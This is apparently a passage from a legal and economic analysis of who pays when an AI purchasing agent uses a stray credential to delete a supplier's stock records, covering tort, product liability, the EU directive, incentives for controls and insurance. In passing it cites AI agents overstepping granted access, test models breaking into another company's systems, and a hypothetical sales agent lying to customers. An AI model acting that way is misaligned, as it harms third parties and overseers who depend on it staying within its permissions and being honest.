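Even if the purchasing agent is a product, US product liability covers the supplier's loss only if it results from injury to people or damage to property other than the product itself. It does not cover purely economic loss, and negligence law usually doesn't either.

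Suppose the supplier spent $60,000 rebuilding its records and lost $340,000 in sales while it could not tell what was in its warehouse. The supplier can claim both amounts if the records count as property, because the lost sales resulted from damage to that property. Otherwise, it may recover nothing.

Courts interpreting insurance policies have disagreed about whether losing data or software counts as property damage. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that a power cut had caused "physical damage" when computers lost their programming, although the machines still worked. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property. Neither court was deciding a tort claim, but either side could use their reasoning. The New York decision that electronic records can be the subject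 of conversion also supports the supplier, though conversion is a different tort.

The supplier's customers are in a worse position. A garage that lost a week's business because the supplier could not ship its parts owned none of the records. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the company that had chartered the boat lost the use of it during repairs. The US Supreme Court held that the dock did not have to compensate the charterer. The garage's claim would fail for the same reason.

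The distributor would also have trouble using tort law to recover its own losses from the builder. If it paid more than it wanted to for the 1,000 parts, the AI agent has merely performed badly, and the distributor's remedy depends on its contract with the builder, which limits the builder's liability to $12,000.

### Proving what caused the deletion

The supplier must also show that the alleged fault caused the deletion. This is difficult if the fault lies in the model's training or testing. If the builder never tested its AI agent with stray credentials, the builder can argue that such tests might have missed the problem, and Herbosch accepts that even a well-trained AI agent sometimes makes harmful mistakes.

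Herbosch compares this with medical malpractice, where nobody may know whether a patient would have recovered with proper treatment. Some courts compensate the patient for the lost chance of recovery. Suppose better training would have prevented 40% of deletions like this one. The supplier would get nothing under the usual rule, which requires proof that better training would more likely than not have prevented the loss. With compensation for a lost chance, it would get 40% of its loss, or $160,000. But courts rarely award this kind of compensation outside medical cases.

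Ramakrishnan points to a more general way to help claimants. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Testing with stray credentials is meant to prevent accidents like the deletion, so on this reasoning the missing tests could be enough to get the supplier's case to a jury.

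Causation is much easier to prove if the complaint is about the software surrounding the model. If that software had limited the AI agent to its assigned credentials, the agent could not have logged in to the supplier's system with the stray one, whatever the model tried to do. The supplier should therefore focus on the missing restriction and make the model's training a secondary argument.

### Agents that deployers have altered

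A seller is generally liable only for defects that existed when the product left its control. Suppose the builder included a confirmation step, and the distributor switched it off because employees found it annoying. The builder would argue that the product was safe when sold and that the distributor made it dangerous.

Two New York cases about machinery suggest how a court might respond. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The state's highest court held the manufacturer not liable. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim continue over a forklift without its overhead guard, because the manufacturer had designed the guard to be removable. A switch in the settings menu is like the removable guard, but if the distributor had to rewrite the builder's code to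 avoid the confirmation step, that would be more like cutting a hole in the gate.

AI agents can also change through further training. If the distributor trained the agent on two years of its own purchasing records, the supplier would find it hard to prove that the defect was there at the start. But a builder that hosts its agent and updates it every week keeps control of it, so the supplier could reasonably ask a court to judge the version running on the day of the deletion.

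### The EU directive and the AI LEAD Act

The European Union has resolved several of these problems by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software, whether installed or used over the internet, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to propose an alternative design. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and a manufacturer remains responsible for defects in updates under its control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer.

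The directive also makes proof easier for claimants. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

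None of this would help a European supplier if an AI agent deleted its stock records. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, not companies. Even a parts dealer trading as an individual could not claim for the lost records, because the directive excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. A family could claim if an agent deleted its holiday photographs. The supplier would need a claim under national law, usually one based on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

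The AI LEAD Act, a US bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would also treat AI systems as products. It would create a federal right to sue AI developers under product liability principles and extend liability to deployers that substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

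### Negligence in choosing and supervising software

The supplier cannot bring a product liability claim against the distributor, because the distributor did not sell the purchasing agent. The supplier can sue the distributor for negligence instead.

If the purchasing agent were a clerk, the supplier could rely on § 7.05 of the Restatement. That section makes a principal liable for harm caused by the principal's own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Unlike respondeat superior, this rule can apply even when the clerk acted outside the scope of employment.

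The purchasing agent is not a legal agent, so § 7.05 does not strictly apply. The supplier can instead rely on section 307 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), which has a similar rule for any instrumentality, "whether a human being or a thing". It is negligent to use one if the user knows or should know that it is so incompetent, inappropriate or defective that using it creates an unreasonable risk to others. A court can therefore hold a company responsible for carelessly choosing or supervising software without comparing the software to an employee.

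The supplier's strongest evidence would be an earlier warning. Suppose that in March, a month before the deletion, the purchasing agent had used a stray credential to open another company's price list, and the distributor's IT manager had seen the alert and done nothing. The distributor would then find it hard to argue that it had supervised the software reasonably. Without such a warning, the supplier could still argue that nobody should have left the credential in a folder the AI agent could search, since moving the file would have taken a minute.

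Herbosch would expect more care from deployers that know more. A large company with its own software engineers should test a purchasing agent before connecting it to other companies' systems. A small distributor may have little choice but to trust the builder. If the builder said that the AI agent could not use unassigned credentials, the distributor may have acted reasonably, and the supplier would do better to sue the builder.

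The supplier's negligence claim would fail if nobody was careless, for example if the AI agent found the password in a scanned letter that everyone had forgotten.

### How well ordinary tort law copes

Herbosch argues that tort law needs only targeted changes to handle AI agents. Herbosch answers critics who call AI too unpredictable for negligence by citing the rule that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and adds that current AI systems perform specific, limited tasks. The last point does not describe the AI agents of late 2026 well, but incidents such as the PocketOS deletion support the same conclusion.

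The changes Herbosch wants are bigger than "targeted" suggests. Herbosch would ideally make developers strictly liable for most of the harm their AI agents cause, with exceptions where a deployer made an informed choice to rely on the agent or where society gets much of the benefit. In the second case, insurance or public subsidies could cover some of the losses. Herbosch recognises that current law is far from this, since design defect claims mostly depend on reasonableness and product liability excludes economic loss. Courts can decide cases about AI agents under existing rules, but those rules will leave many victims uncompensated.

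Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main tort for general-purpose AI models, partly because product liability applies only when someone sells or distributes a product. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems and had not sold them, so Hugging Face would have no product liability claim. It could argue instead that OpenAI had tested them carelessly. Product liability would also not apply if thieves stole a poorly guarded model and used it to attack someone.

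Negligence also covers failures unrelated to a product's design. Suppose the builder employs six people to review alerts about suspicious behaviour by its customers' AI agents, then cuts the team to one. An alert about the supplier's credential goes unread for two days, and the deletion follows. The builder may have been negligent even though the product hasn't changed.

Product liability can also serve outsiders poorly because it developed to protect consumers. After a bomber used fertiliser to attack a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, victims sued companies they said had made the fertiliser. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected their product claim because they had not shown that it was less safe than a farmer would expect. The supplier could face a similar argument if a court considered only what buyers expect of a purchasing agent, because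 the distributor might have welcomed software that would do anything to get an order through.

Catherine Sharkey is probably the most prominent supporter of product liability for AI. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Sharkey argues that claimants can use a developer's choices about cleaning training data and testing models as evidence in a product claim. Sharkey takes as a model the US system for medical devices, in which lawsuits can reveal risks that regulators did not find before approving a device. Ramakrishnan agrees that a developer's choices can be relevant, but thinks jurors told to compare designs may give those choices the wrong weight.

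The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ramakrishnan is open to strict product liability for some especially bad behaviour by AI models, while Sharkey and Kenneth Abraham argue in a forthcoming article, *Untangling AI Liability*, that negligence should govern some AI harms and product liability others. Many states let a claimant bring both claims together, and the supplier should do so. Its product claim is strongest if it can point to a missing feature, and its negligence claim if the problem was poor testing or supervision.

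Ramakrishnan also admits that negligence law has a serious gap. Suppose a company's AI sales agent lies to customers to increase profits, and the customers lose money. The developer may have been careless, but it usually owes strangers no duty to protect them from purely economic loss. Ramakrishnan would have courts create a duty to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) offers some support. In that case, New York's highest court allowed a negligent supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, although the loss was purely economic. The majority emphasised that the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud.

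A second proposal, from Ramakrishnan, would let the claimant's case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if an AI model has clearly malfunctioned. Using another company's credential without permission and wiping its records should qualify, since a person who did that might well have committed a crime. The supplier would not need to hire an expert to explain the builder's testing, but the builder could still persuade the jury that it had been careful.

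This brings back the comparison with a human that the tool-based approach was supposed to avoid. Huberman would also judge the software's conduct by human standards, but would then hold the deployer liable however careful it had been. Ramakrishnan treats the software's conduct only as evidence that the developer was negligent. Ramakrishnan's approach is easier to fit into existing law, but it leaves the supplier without compensation if the jury finds that the developer was not negligent.

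Developers already defend themselves by emphasising the care they took. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers may still dispute what they could have known about a user. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. The company says it could not have known about the gunman's plan and had no duty to warn anyone. That argument would not help the builder of the purchasing agent, because nobody at the distributor was planning a crime.

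### Which rules apply to which event

The seller's and the customer's claims need contract law, with or without agency law, and tort law adds little to them. The supplier's claim depends on tort law.

| Body of law | $80,000 order | $600 refund | Deleted stock records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic contracting rules | Probably bind the distributor | Probably bind the distributor | Do not apply |
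| Actual authority | None, because of the $50,000 ceiling | None, because of the refund policy | Does not decide a tort claim |
| Apparent authority | Binds the distributor unless the seller should have known about the ceiling | Binds the distributor unless the customer should have known about the policy | Does not help the supplier |
| Ratification | Binds the distributor if it knowingly keeps the parts | Binds the distributor if it knowingly approves the refund | Unlikely |
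| Respondeat superior | Does not apply | Does not apply | Helps only if a court extends it to software |
| Negligence | Does not help the seller recover the price | Helps only if the customer relied on the promise and lost money | Supports a claim against any careless company, if the records count as property |
| US product liability | Does not apply | Does not apply | Supports a claim against the builder, and perhaps the model developer, if the software is a defective product and the records count as property |
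| EU Product Liability Directive | Does not apply | Does not apply | Excludes companies' claims and professional data |

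## How each rule affects spending on controllable agents

A rule that makes the distributor compensate the supplier for its $400,000 loss also affects how much deployers and developers will spend on permission limits, logs and stop buttons before the next deletion. Agency law could discourage that spending because it ties a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs to the principal's control over the agent.

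### Avoiding liability by giving up control

Oliver argues that the more autonomous an agent is, the less likely its principal is to be liable for its torts, and that companies "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Oliver calls agency law "a poor foundation" for regulating AI. Kolt quotes this objection, and Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* dates Oliver's work to 2021.

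Companies already limit their liability by giving up some control over workers. A delivery firm that lets drivers choose their own hours and routes has a stronger argument that they are independent contractors, and it is usually not liable for contractors' accidents. But the firm loses useful control, such as the ability to tell a driver to be at the depot at 8 a.m. A company that leaves its AI agent unsupervised loses much less and saves the cost of supervision, so it has more reason to try to limit its liability this way.

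One reply, which Chang makes about Workday, is that the right to control counts legally even if no one uses it. On this view, the distributor cannot escape liability by ignoring a stop button it already has. But it could keep little right to control by buying a product without a stop button or signing a contract that leaves every setting to the builder.

A court could respond by counting control that the distributor could have bought in a comparable product at a reasonable price. Ayres and Balkin support this approach by including companies' "choices to use AI in the first place" among the risks the law should regulate. Buying an AI agent that nobody can stop would then be a reason for liability. But the court would have to ask what a sensible company would have bought, which is close to applying negligence.

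Kolt proposes two other criteria for dividing liability: how well each company could have prevented the harm, and what resources it has to remedy it afterwards. A court would consider a company's access to information such as safety tests, its ability to change the AI agent's design or operation, and its technical and financial resources. In the running example, the application builder could have restricted the AI agent to assigned credentials and may be able to pay, so it would probably bear more of the loss than a distributor with $20,000 in the bank.

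Kolt's test has a milder version of the problem it is meant to solve, because if access to safety tests increases a developer's liability, the developer can reduce its liability by running fewer tests. A court should therefore ask what the developer could reasonably have found out. Kolt notices a similar side effect in the rule that agents with special skills must meet a higher standard. Applied to AI agents, the rule could lead well-funded developers to avoid building specialised agents and leave that work to companies that build less safe ones.

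A policy brief by the think tank interface uses automated cars as a model for AI agents. British law shifts responsibility from drivers to manufacturers and software developers as cars become more autonomous. If courts treated AI agents the same way, a deployer that gave up control would pay less, but the victim could still sue someone. The comparison is weaker when the deployer chooses how much control to keep, because a passenger cannot add safety controls to an automated car, while the distributor can usually decide whether an employee must approve deletions.

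### The economic case for making principals pay

*The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes 1984) compares vicarious liability with a rule under which only the agent pays. If the agent can pay and the principal and agent can negotiate easily, the choice of rule makes little difference, because they will divide the risk between themselves by contract. The choice matters much more when the agent has no money. A driver without savings has little to lose from a lawsuit, so a rule that makes only the driver pay gives neither the driver nor the employer enough reason to prevent accidents.

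According to a survey of this research on FindLaw, economists agree that vicarious liability is more likely to help when there is a larger gap between the agent's assets and the likely damages. Software has no assets of its own, so the gap is the full amount of the damages.

The case for vicarious liability also depends on how well the principal can observe the agent's care. An employer that cannot see how carefully its drivers drive has to rely on bonuses and penalties tied to accidents. Sykes explains that penalties do little if the agent is too poor to pay them, and that bonuses large enough to work may cost more than the agent's services are worth. Software does not respond to bonuses and penalties as an employee does, but the distributor does not need them if it can read the AI agent's log and change its permissions. If it can do neither, it can reduce the risk only by using the AI agent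 less or replacing it.

Another of Sykes's arguments fits AI agents less well. Employers usually bear risk better than employees, partly because a company with many employees can predict its average losses. Sykes writes that a large pool of similar agents creates "instant diversification". But diversification works only if the agents make mistakes independently, and 500 copies of an AI agent may all make the same mistake after the same update.

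Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, prefer strict liability for rare failures that hit many people at once. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm, while a fault rule would require it to work out how likely the failure was and how likely it should have been.

### A worked example

Suppose a deployer can add narrower permissions, readable logs and an automatic halt to its AI agent for $6,000 a year. Without these controls, the agent has a 5% chance each year of causing an outsider a $400,000 loss, an expected loss of $20,000. The controls reduce the chance to 1% and the expected loss to $4,000. They prevent $16,000 of expected loss for $6,000, so a good rule should lead somebody to pay for them.

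The numbers are invented. The example assumes that companies care only about their average costs, that each AI agent causes at most one loss a year, and that customers do not demand controls for reasons of their own. The table gives the yearly cost to whichever company decides on the controls, including the $6,000 for the controls if it has them.

| Rule | Cost without controls | Cost with controls |
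|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, deployer can pay in full | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Strict liability, deployer has $100,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| Negligence, deployer can pay in full | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Negligence, deployer has $100,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Liability only for deployers that have controls | $0 | $10,000 |
| Design defect, victim has a 50% chance of proving it | $10,000 | $6,000 |
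| Design defect, 50% chance of proof, half the loss unrecoverable | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Apparent authority covers a quarter of the losses | $5,000 | $7,000 |

#### Deployers that cannot pay

A strictly liable deployer that can pay damages in full will buy the controls if it can tell whether they work. If it cannot verify the builder's claim that the automatic halt works, it has little reason to spend $6,000 on it.

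A deployer with $100,000 in assets will not buy the controls. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since that is all they can lose. For the deployer with $100,000, reducing the chance of a loss by four percentage points saves $4,000 in expected liability, which is less than the controls cost. It would need more than $150,000 in assets for the controls to be worth buying.

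Shavell finds that this problem is less severe under negligence, because proper care removes liability instead of only making it less likely. If a court treats the controls as reasonable care, a deployer risks 5% of its assets each year without them and nothing with them, so it will buy them if it has more than $120,000. A deployer with $130,000 would therefore buy the controls under negligence but not under strict liability.

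Shavell's model treats care as effort that costs the injurer no money. The later paper *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care does cost money, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence. One reason is that a company close to insolvency pays for care partly with money its victims would otherwise collect. If the deployer spends $6,000 on controls and then causes the loss anyway, the supplier collects $6,000 less. In this example, that only lowers the amount the deployer needs under strict liability from $150,000 to $148,500, and negligence still does better.

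Negligence requires more from the court, though, because the judge or jury has to decide whether a careful company would have bought these controls, which depends on their cost and effectiveness. Buiten and colleagues describe a version of the fault rule that makes the injurer pay only for the extra risk it created. With this example's probabilities of 5% and 1%, a company without controls would pay four-fifths of the loss, or $320,000. A deployer that can pay its damages would then have the same incentive as under strict liability, $16,000 a year, but a court would rarely know either probability.

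#### Liability that depends on having controls

The rule that Oliver fears would make the deployer liable only if it had the controls. A deployer that bought them would pay $6,000, plus another $4,000 in expected damages. A deployer without them would pay nothing, so no deployer in the example would buy them.

If the right to control counts, both deployers are liable, so the careful one is again $10,000 better off. But a deployer that can also sign away that right again pays nothing.

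#### Defect rules and failed guardrails

Under a defect rule, the developer decides whether to build the controls, and pays if the victim proves that the product was defective without them. The developer's expected cost of leaving them out is $20,000 multiplied by the chance of proof, so it will build them if that chance is above 30%. If half the loss is unrecoverable, for example because a court treats lost sales as pure economic loss, it will build them only if the chance is above 60%.

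The chance of proof accounts for every way a claim can fail. The supplier might not find out which model the AI agent used, its expert might fail to persuade the jury, or the court might hold that hosted software is a service. By making claims easier to prove, rules that require companies to keep and disclose logs could lead developers to build more controls even if the definition of a defect stayed the same.

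These thresholds also assume that a developer with controls pays nothing when those controls fail. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, identifies a rule that would make this assumption false. If courts ask whether a safety guardrail departed from what the developer intended, any guardrail that fails could count as a defect. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because the developer pays for having tried to make the product safer.

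In the example, the tax would add $4,000 a year to the cost of building the controls. The developer would then build them only if the chance of proof was above 50%.

Geistfeld would instead ask whether the guardrail performed more dangerously than consumers would expect, and thinks that well-informed consumers do not expect it to remove every risk. This test would lower the threshold back to 30%. But the supplier, who never saw a warning about the purchasing agent, would then bear the losses that well-warned buyers expect.

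#### Notices in place of controls

Apparent authority covers only some of the harm an AI agent can do. Suppose a quarter of the expected losses come from orders and promises that bind the deployer, and the rest from events such as the deletion. If apparent authority is the only rule in force, the controls save the deployer $4,000 a year and are not worth buying.

A notice on the deployer's emails, such as "An employee must confirm any order of $50,000 or more", might reduce its liability by the same $4,000 and cost $500. The deployer would choose the notice, even though it does nothing to stop the AI agent.

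Letting a notice shift some of the loss to the seller can be a good result. Rasmusen (2004) points out that the agent ordinarily cannot be made to bear the loss from an unauthorised contract, because the agent is too poor or too hard to sue. The law then has to choose between the principal and the third party, as it always does with software. If a seller can prevent a bad order by reading a one-line notice and making a phone call, it makes sense to put some of the risk on the seller. If sellers never read the notice, it shifts the loss to them without preventing it.

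#### Looking at the log

Ratification gives companies reasons both to read their logs and to avoid reading them. A distributor that promptly finds an unauthorised order for parts can cancel it and owe nothing, so it benefits from having useful logs and employees who act on them. But a distributor that reads about the order and keeps the parts anyway is in a worse position than one that never looked.

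A company that doubts its employees will react in time may prefer not to monitor its AI agents, at least until it has had enough warning for its ignorance to count as wilful.

#### Controls that work less well

Now suppose employees approve most confirmation requests without reading them, so the controls reduce the yearly chance of a loss from 5% to 3% instead of 1%. They prevent $8,000 of expected loss and are still worth $6,000.

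A strictly liable deployer that can pay damages in full still buys controllable agents, but gains only $2,000 a year from them. It also has a reason to make them work better, because each percentage point of improvement is worth another $4,000. A smaller deployer needs $300,000 in assets before it will buy them, up from $150,000.

The developer's threshold under the defect rule stays at 30%. A developer that has built the controls avoids liability whether they reduce the risk to 1% or 3%, unless the victim can prove that the confirmation step was badly designed. The defect rule therefore gives developers a strong reason to include a confirmation step, but less reason to check whether people read it.

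### When two companies have to act

The analysis so far has assumed that one company decides on the controls alone. In practice, narrow permissions need work from both the application builder, whose software has to enforce them, and the distributor, which has to specify which credentials go with each task.

If either company could prevent the harm alone, Buiten and colleagues would ideally hold liable the one that can do so more cheaply, which economists call the least-cost avoider. Gabison and Xian note that this is often the provider of the AI agent, because users may be unable to detect a defect or correct one they have found. But the provider cannot anticipate everything users will do with its product. Gabison and Xian conclude that providers and users should divide the risk by contract, after legislators and courts have made clear who is initially liable.

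The problem is harder if each company's work is useless without the other's. Suppose the builder's work costs $5,000 a year, the distributor's costs $1,000, and together they prevent $16,000 in losses. If a court makes the builder bear a quarter of every loss, the builder would have to spend $5,000 to save $4,000, so it does nothing, and the distributor's $1,000 would be wasted. An equal split would save the builder $8,000 if both companies did their work, so the builder would spend the $5,000 only if it trusted the distributor to do its part.

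Making each company pay the whole loss would solve this, but the supplier would collect its $400,000 twice. Buiten and colleagues also suggest that a company that cannot prove its own care should bear the entire loss. That rule would suit AI agents well because it would give both companies a reason to keep good logs.

#### Supervision and accuracy

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies a similar division of work. In its model, a professional such as a doctor receives a recommendation from an AI system and decides whether to put effort into checking it. The developer decides how much to invest in the system's accuracy, and the doctor cannot see that amount.

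Making the doctor liable gives the doctor the right incentive to check, but the developer has a reason to invest in accuracy only if it is liable itself. De Chiara and colleagues favour doctor liability only when checking is critical, and they expect developer liability to become the better rule as the technology improves. They also find that more accurate technology can backfire, because the doctor may stop checking while checking is still worthwhile.

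Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) model an algorithm that advises a user who puts too little effort into forming a judgment. They find that sharing liability may increase the user's effort, but can also cause too much or too little investment in accuracy.

In both models, a person receives advice and then acts. The purchasing agent acts before a person does, often at night, and a person can check its work beforehand only if the developer has included a confirmation step. Without that step, making the distributor liable cannot produce a check beforehand. The distributor can look for a product that has the step, but if none on the market does, only the developers can add it.

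De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable unless the user failed to supervise. They warn that applying this rule may require information that courts cannot easily verify. For an AI agent, a log of who approved what could provide much of that information.

#### Making the developer pay the shortfall

De Chiara and colleagues discuss earlier work by Hay and Spier (2005) on products whose users harm other people. If users can pay in full and can see how safe a product is, making only the users liable works well. If users cannot pay in full, making the manufacturer liable for the shortfall may be better.

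In the example, a distributor with $100,000 would leave $300,000 of the loss unpaid. A developer that had to cover this shortfall would expect to pay $15,000 a year without the controls and $3,000 with them. Spending $6,000 on the controls would therefore reduce its expected payments by $12,000. Under this rule, the developer would build the controls even though the distributor would not have bought them, and it would have a reason to check how solvent its customers are.

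A contract can weaken the incentives that a liability rule creates. Suppose the developer is liable, but a distributor that can pay has promised to reimburse it. The developer then bears none of the loss and has no reason of its own to build the controls. If the distributor can check whether the controls exist, it will demand them, and the contract does no harm. If it cannot check, neither company has an adequate incentive, because the developer chooses the design but the distributor bears the loss.

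A builder's promise to indemnify its customers can work as a commitment. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over what its AI software produced. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can encourage customers to adopt the software and give Microsoft a reason to invest more in avoiding infringement. If the purchasing agent's builder promised to cover the first $100,000 of any loss from unassigned credentials, the distributor would have some evidence of the builder's confidence in its permission system. The builder in the running example instead capped its liability at $12,000 and made the distributor reimburse it for outsiders' claims.

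#### How autonomous to make the agent

Developers also choose how autonomous a product is. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) study products such as self-driving cars that can cause ordinary losses but may also carry a risk of harm too extreme for full liability to be practical. They find that making companies pay more than the actual cost of ordinary losses can reduce excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even if the companies do less research.

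On this reasoning, an award of $400,000 for the stock records might be too small to lead the developer to choose the right design, even if the developer pays all of it. US courts do not ordinarily award more than the victim's loss without serious misconduct, so a rule setting higher awards would probably need legislation.

### Insurance

Insurance could help with deployers that cannot pay, but they have little reason to buy it. Suppose an insurer charges exactly the expected loss, which is $20,000 a year without the controls and $4,000 with them. The deployer with $100,000 could buy both the controls and the insurance for $10,000, but its expected cost is only $5,000 if it buys neither. Three-quarters of its premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victim, which is why, according to Shavell, such companies buy too little insurance.

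A legislature could make insurance compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell 2005) finds that this tends to improve care if insurers can observe it, and to weaken care if they cannot. In the example, an insurer that can check the controls offers a $16,000 discount, and the deployer buys them. An insurer that cannot check has to charge every deployer the same premium. A fully insured deployer then saves nothing by buying the controls, so it has even less reason to buy them than when it was uninsured.

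Requiring deployers to own a minimum amount of assets would make inspection unnecessary but could exclude useful businesses. Suppose a small company earns $30,000 a year from its AI agent. With the controls, the agent costs the company and its potential victims a total of $10,000 a year, so the company should keep using it. A rule that only companies with $400,000 in assets may deploy AI agents would prevent this, while compulsory insurance would let the company continue for a $4,000 premium.

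Whether insurers can observe care will depend on the control. In 1986 Shavell contrasted a safety device, whose installation an insurer can easily verify, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which is much harder to judge. An inspector can similarly test a permission limit enforced by a server by sending a forbidden request and seeing whether the server rejects it. It is harder to judge how carefully an employee reviews 300 alerts a day. Insurers will therefore probably reward permission limits more readily than human supervision.

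Some insurers have been moving to limit their cover for AI risks. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several other kinds of liability policy. Even without such an exclusion, the distributor might have lacked cover for the deletion, because the standard US general liability policy provides that electronic data is not tangible property. The distributor would probably need a specialised cyber or technology policy.

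Insurers are cautious partly because many agents can fail at once. An insurer with 1,000 customers like the deployer without controls expects to pay about $20 million a year. If all of them use the same model and a faulty update makes every agent delete records in the same week, the insurer has to pay $400 million.

An insurance exclusion makes a deployer that can pay bear the whole loss itself, so it does not weaken that deployer's incentive to take care. But it removes an insurer that might have inspected the deployer's controls, and it leaves the victims of small deployers without a source of compensation. At least one start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is trying the opposite approach. It launched publicly in 2025 and combines insurance for AI agents with audits against a standard called AIUC-1. If the audits can distinguish good controls from bad ones, Shavell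 would expect this kind of insurance to improve care.

### What companies have built so far

Many developers have built controls without waiting for courts to settle who is liable. At the end of 2025, before California's ban on the autonomy defence took effect, two-thirds of the AI agents in Staufer and colleagues' index had a documented way to pause or stop them. Customer demand, security and reputation are more likely explanations than the threat of any particular liability rule. The worked example leaves out these motives, so it probably overestimates how many companies would go without controls.

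Staufer and colleagues found gaps in usage monitoring, some of which may be gaps only in what developers publish. Even those affect the deployer's incentives, because a distributor comparing products cannot pay extra for a control it does not know about. Making deployers liable will therefore work better if developers also have to disclose what their controls do.

Buyers set spending limits for AI agents on AWS Marketplace and can test a limit with a small order before relying on it. These limits therefore show how deployer liability could work when the control is visible.

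Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who used AI tools to set up an online business, generate its advertisements and handle customer service. When the software quoted the wrong prices, he honoured them, and he continually tested the software to prevent further mistakes. The theory predicts this behaviour from a deployer that pays for its own software's errors. But this is only one company, and it lost its own money through the mistakes, whereas the deleted stock records belonged to somebody else.

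No published study appears to measure how liability affects the design of AI agents. The models by De Chiara and colleagues and by Chen and Hua are theoretical. The index records what developers had documented but not why they built it.

The closest evidence comes from other industries. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2018) studied what happened when US companies that supplied polymers to makers of medical implants suddenly faced a much greater risk of lawsuits. Innovation by their customers, the implant makers, fell sharply. A model developer that faced large claims over purchasing agents might likewise refuse to supply the companies that build them, or might require those companies to install controls. The implant study measured innovation, not safety, so it cannot show which response is more likely.

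Measuring how these rules affect spending will be difficult to do directly, because developers usually sell the same software everywhere. A researcher could compare AI agents on sale in California before and after January 2026, or in the European Union before and after the new Product Liability Directive applies, but a strict rule in one place may change the product for everyone and leave no unaffected group for comparison.
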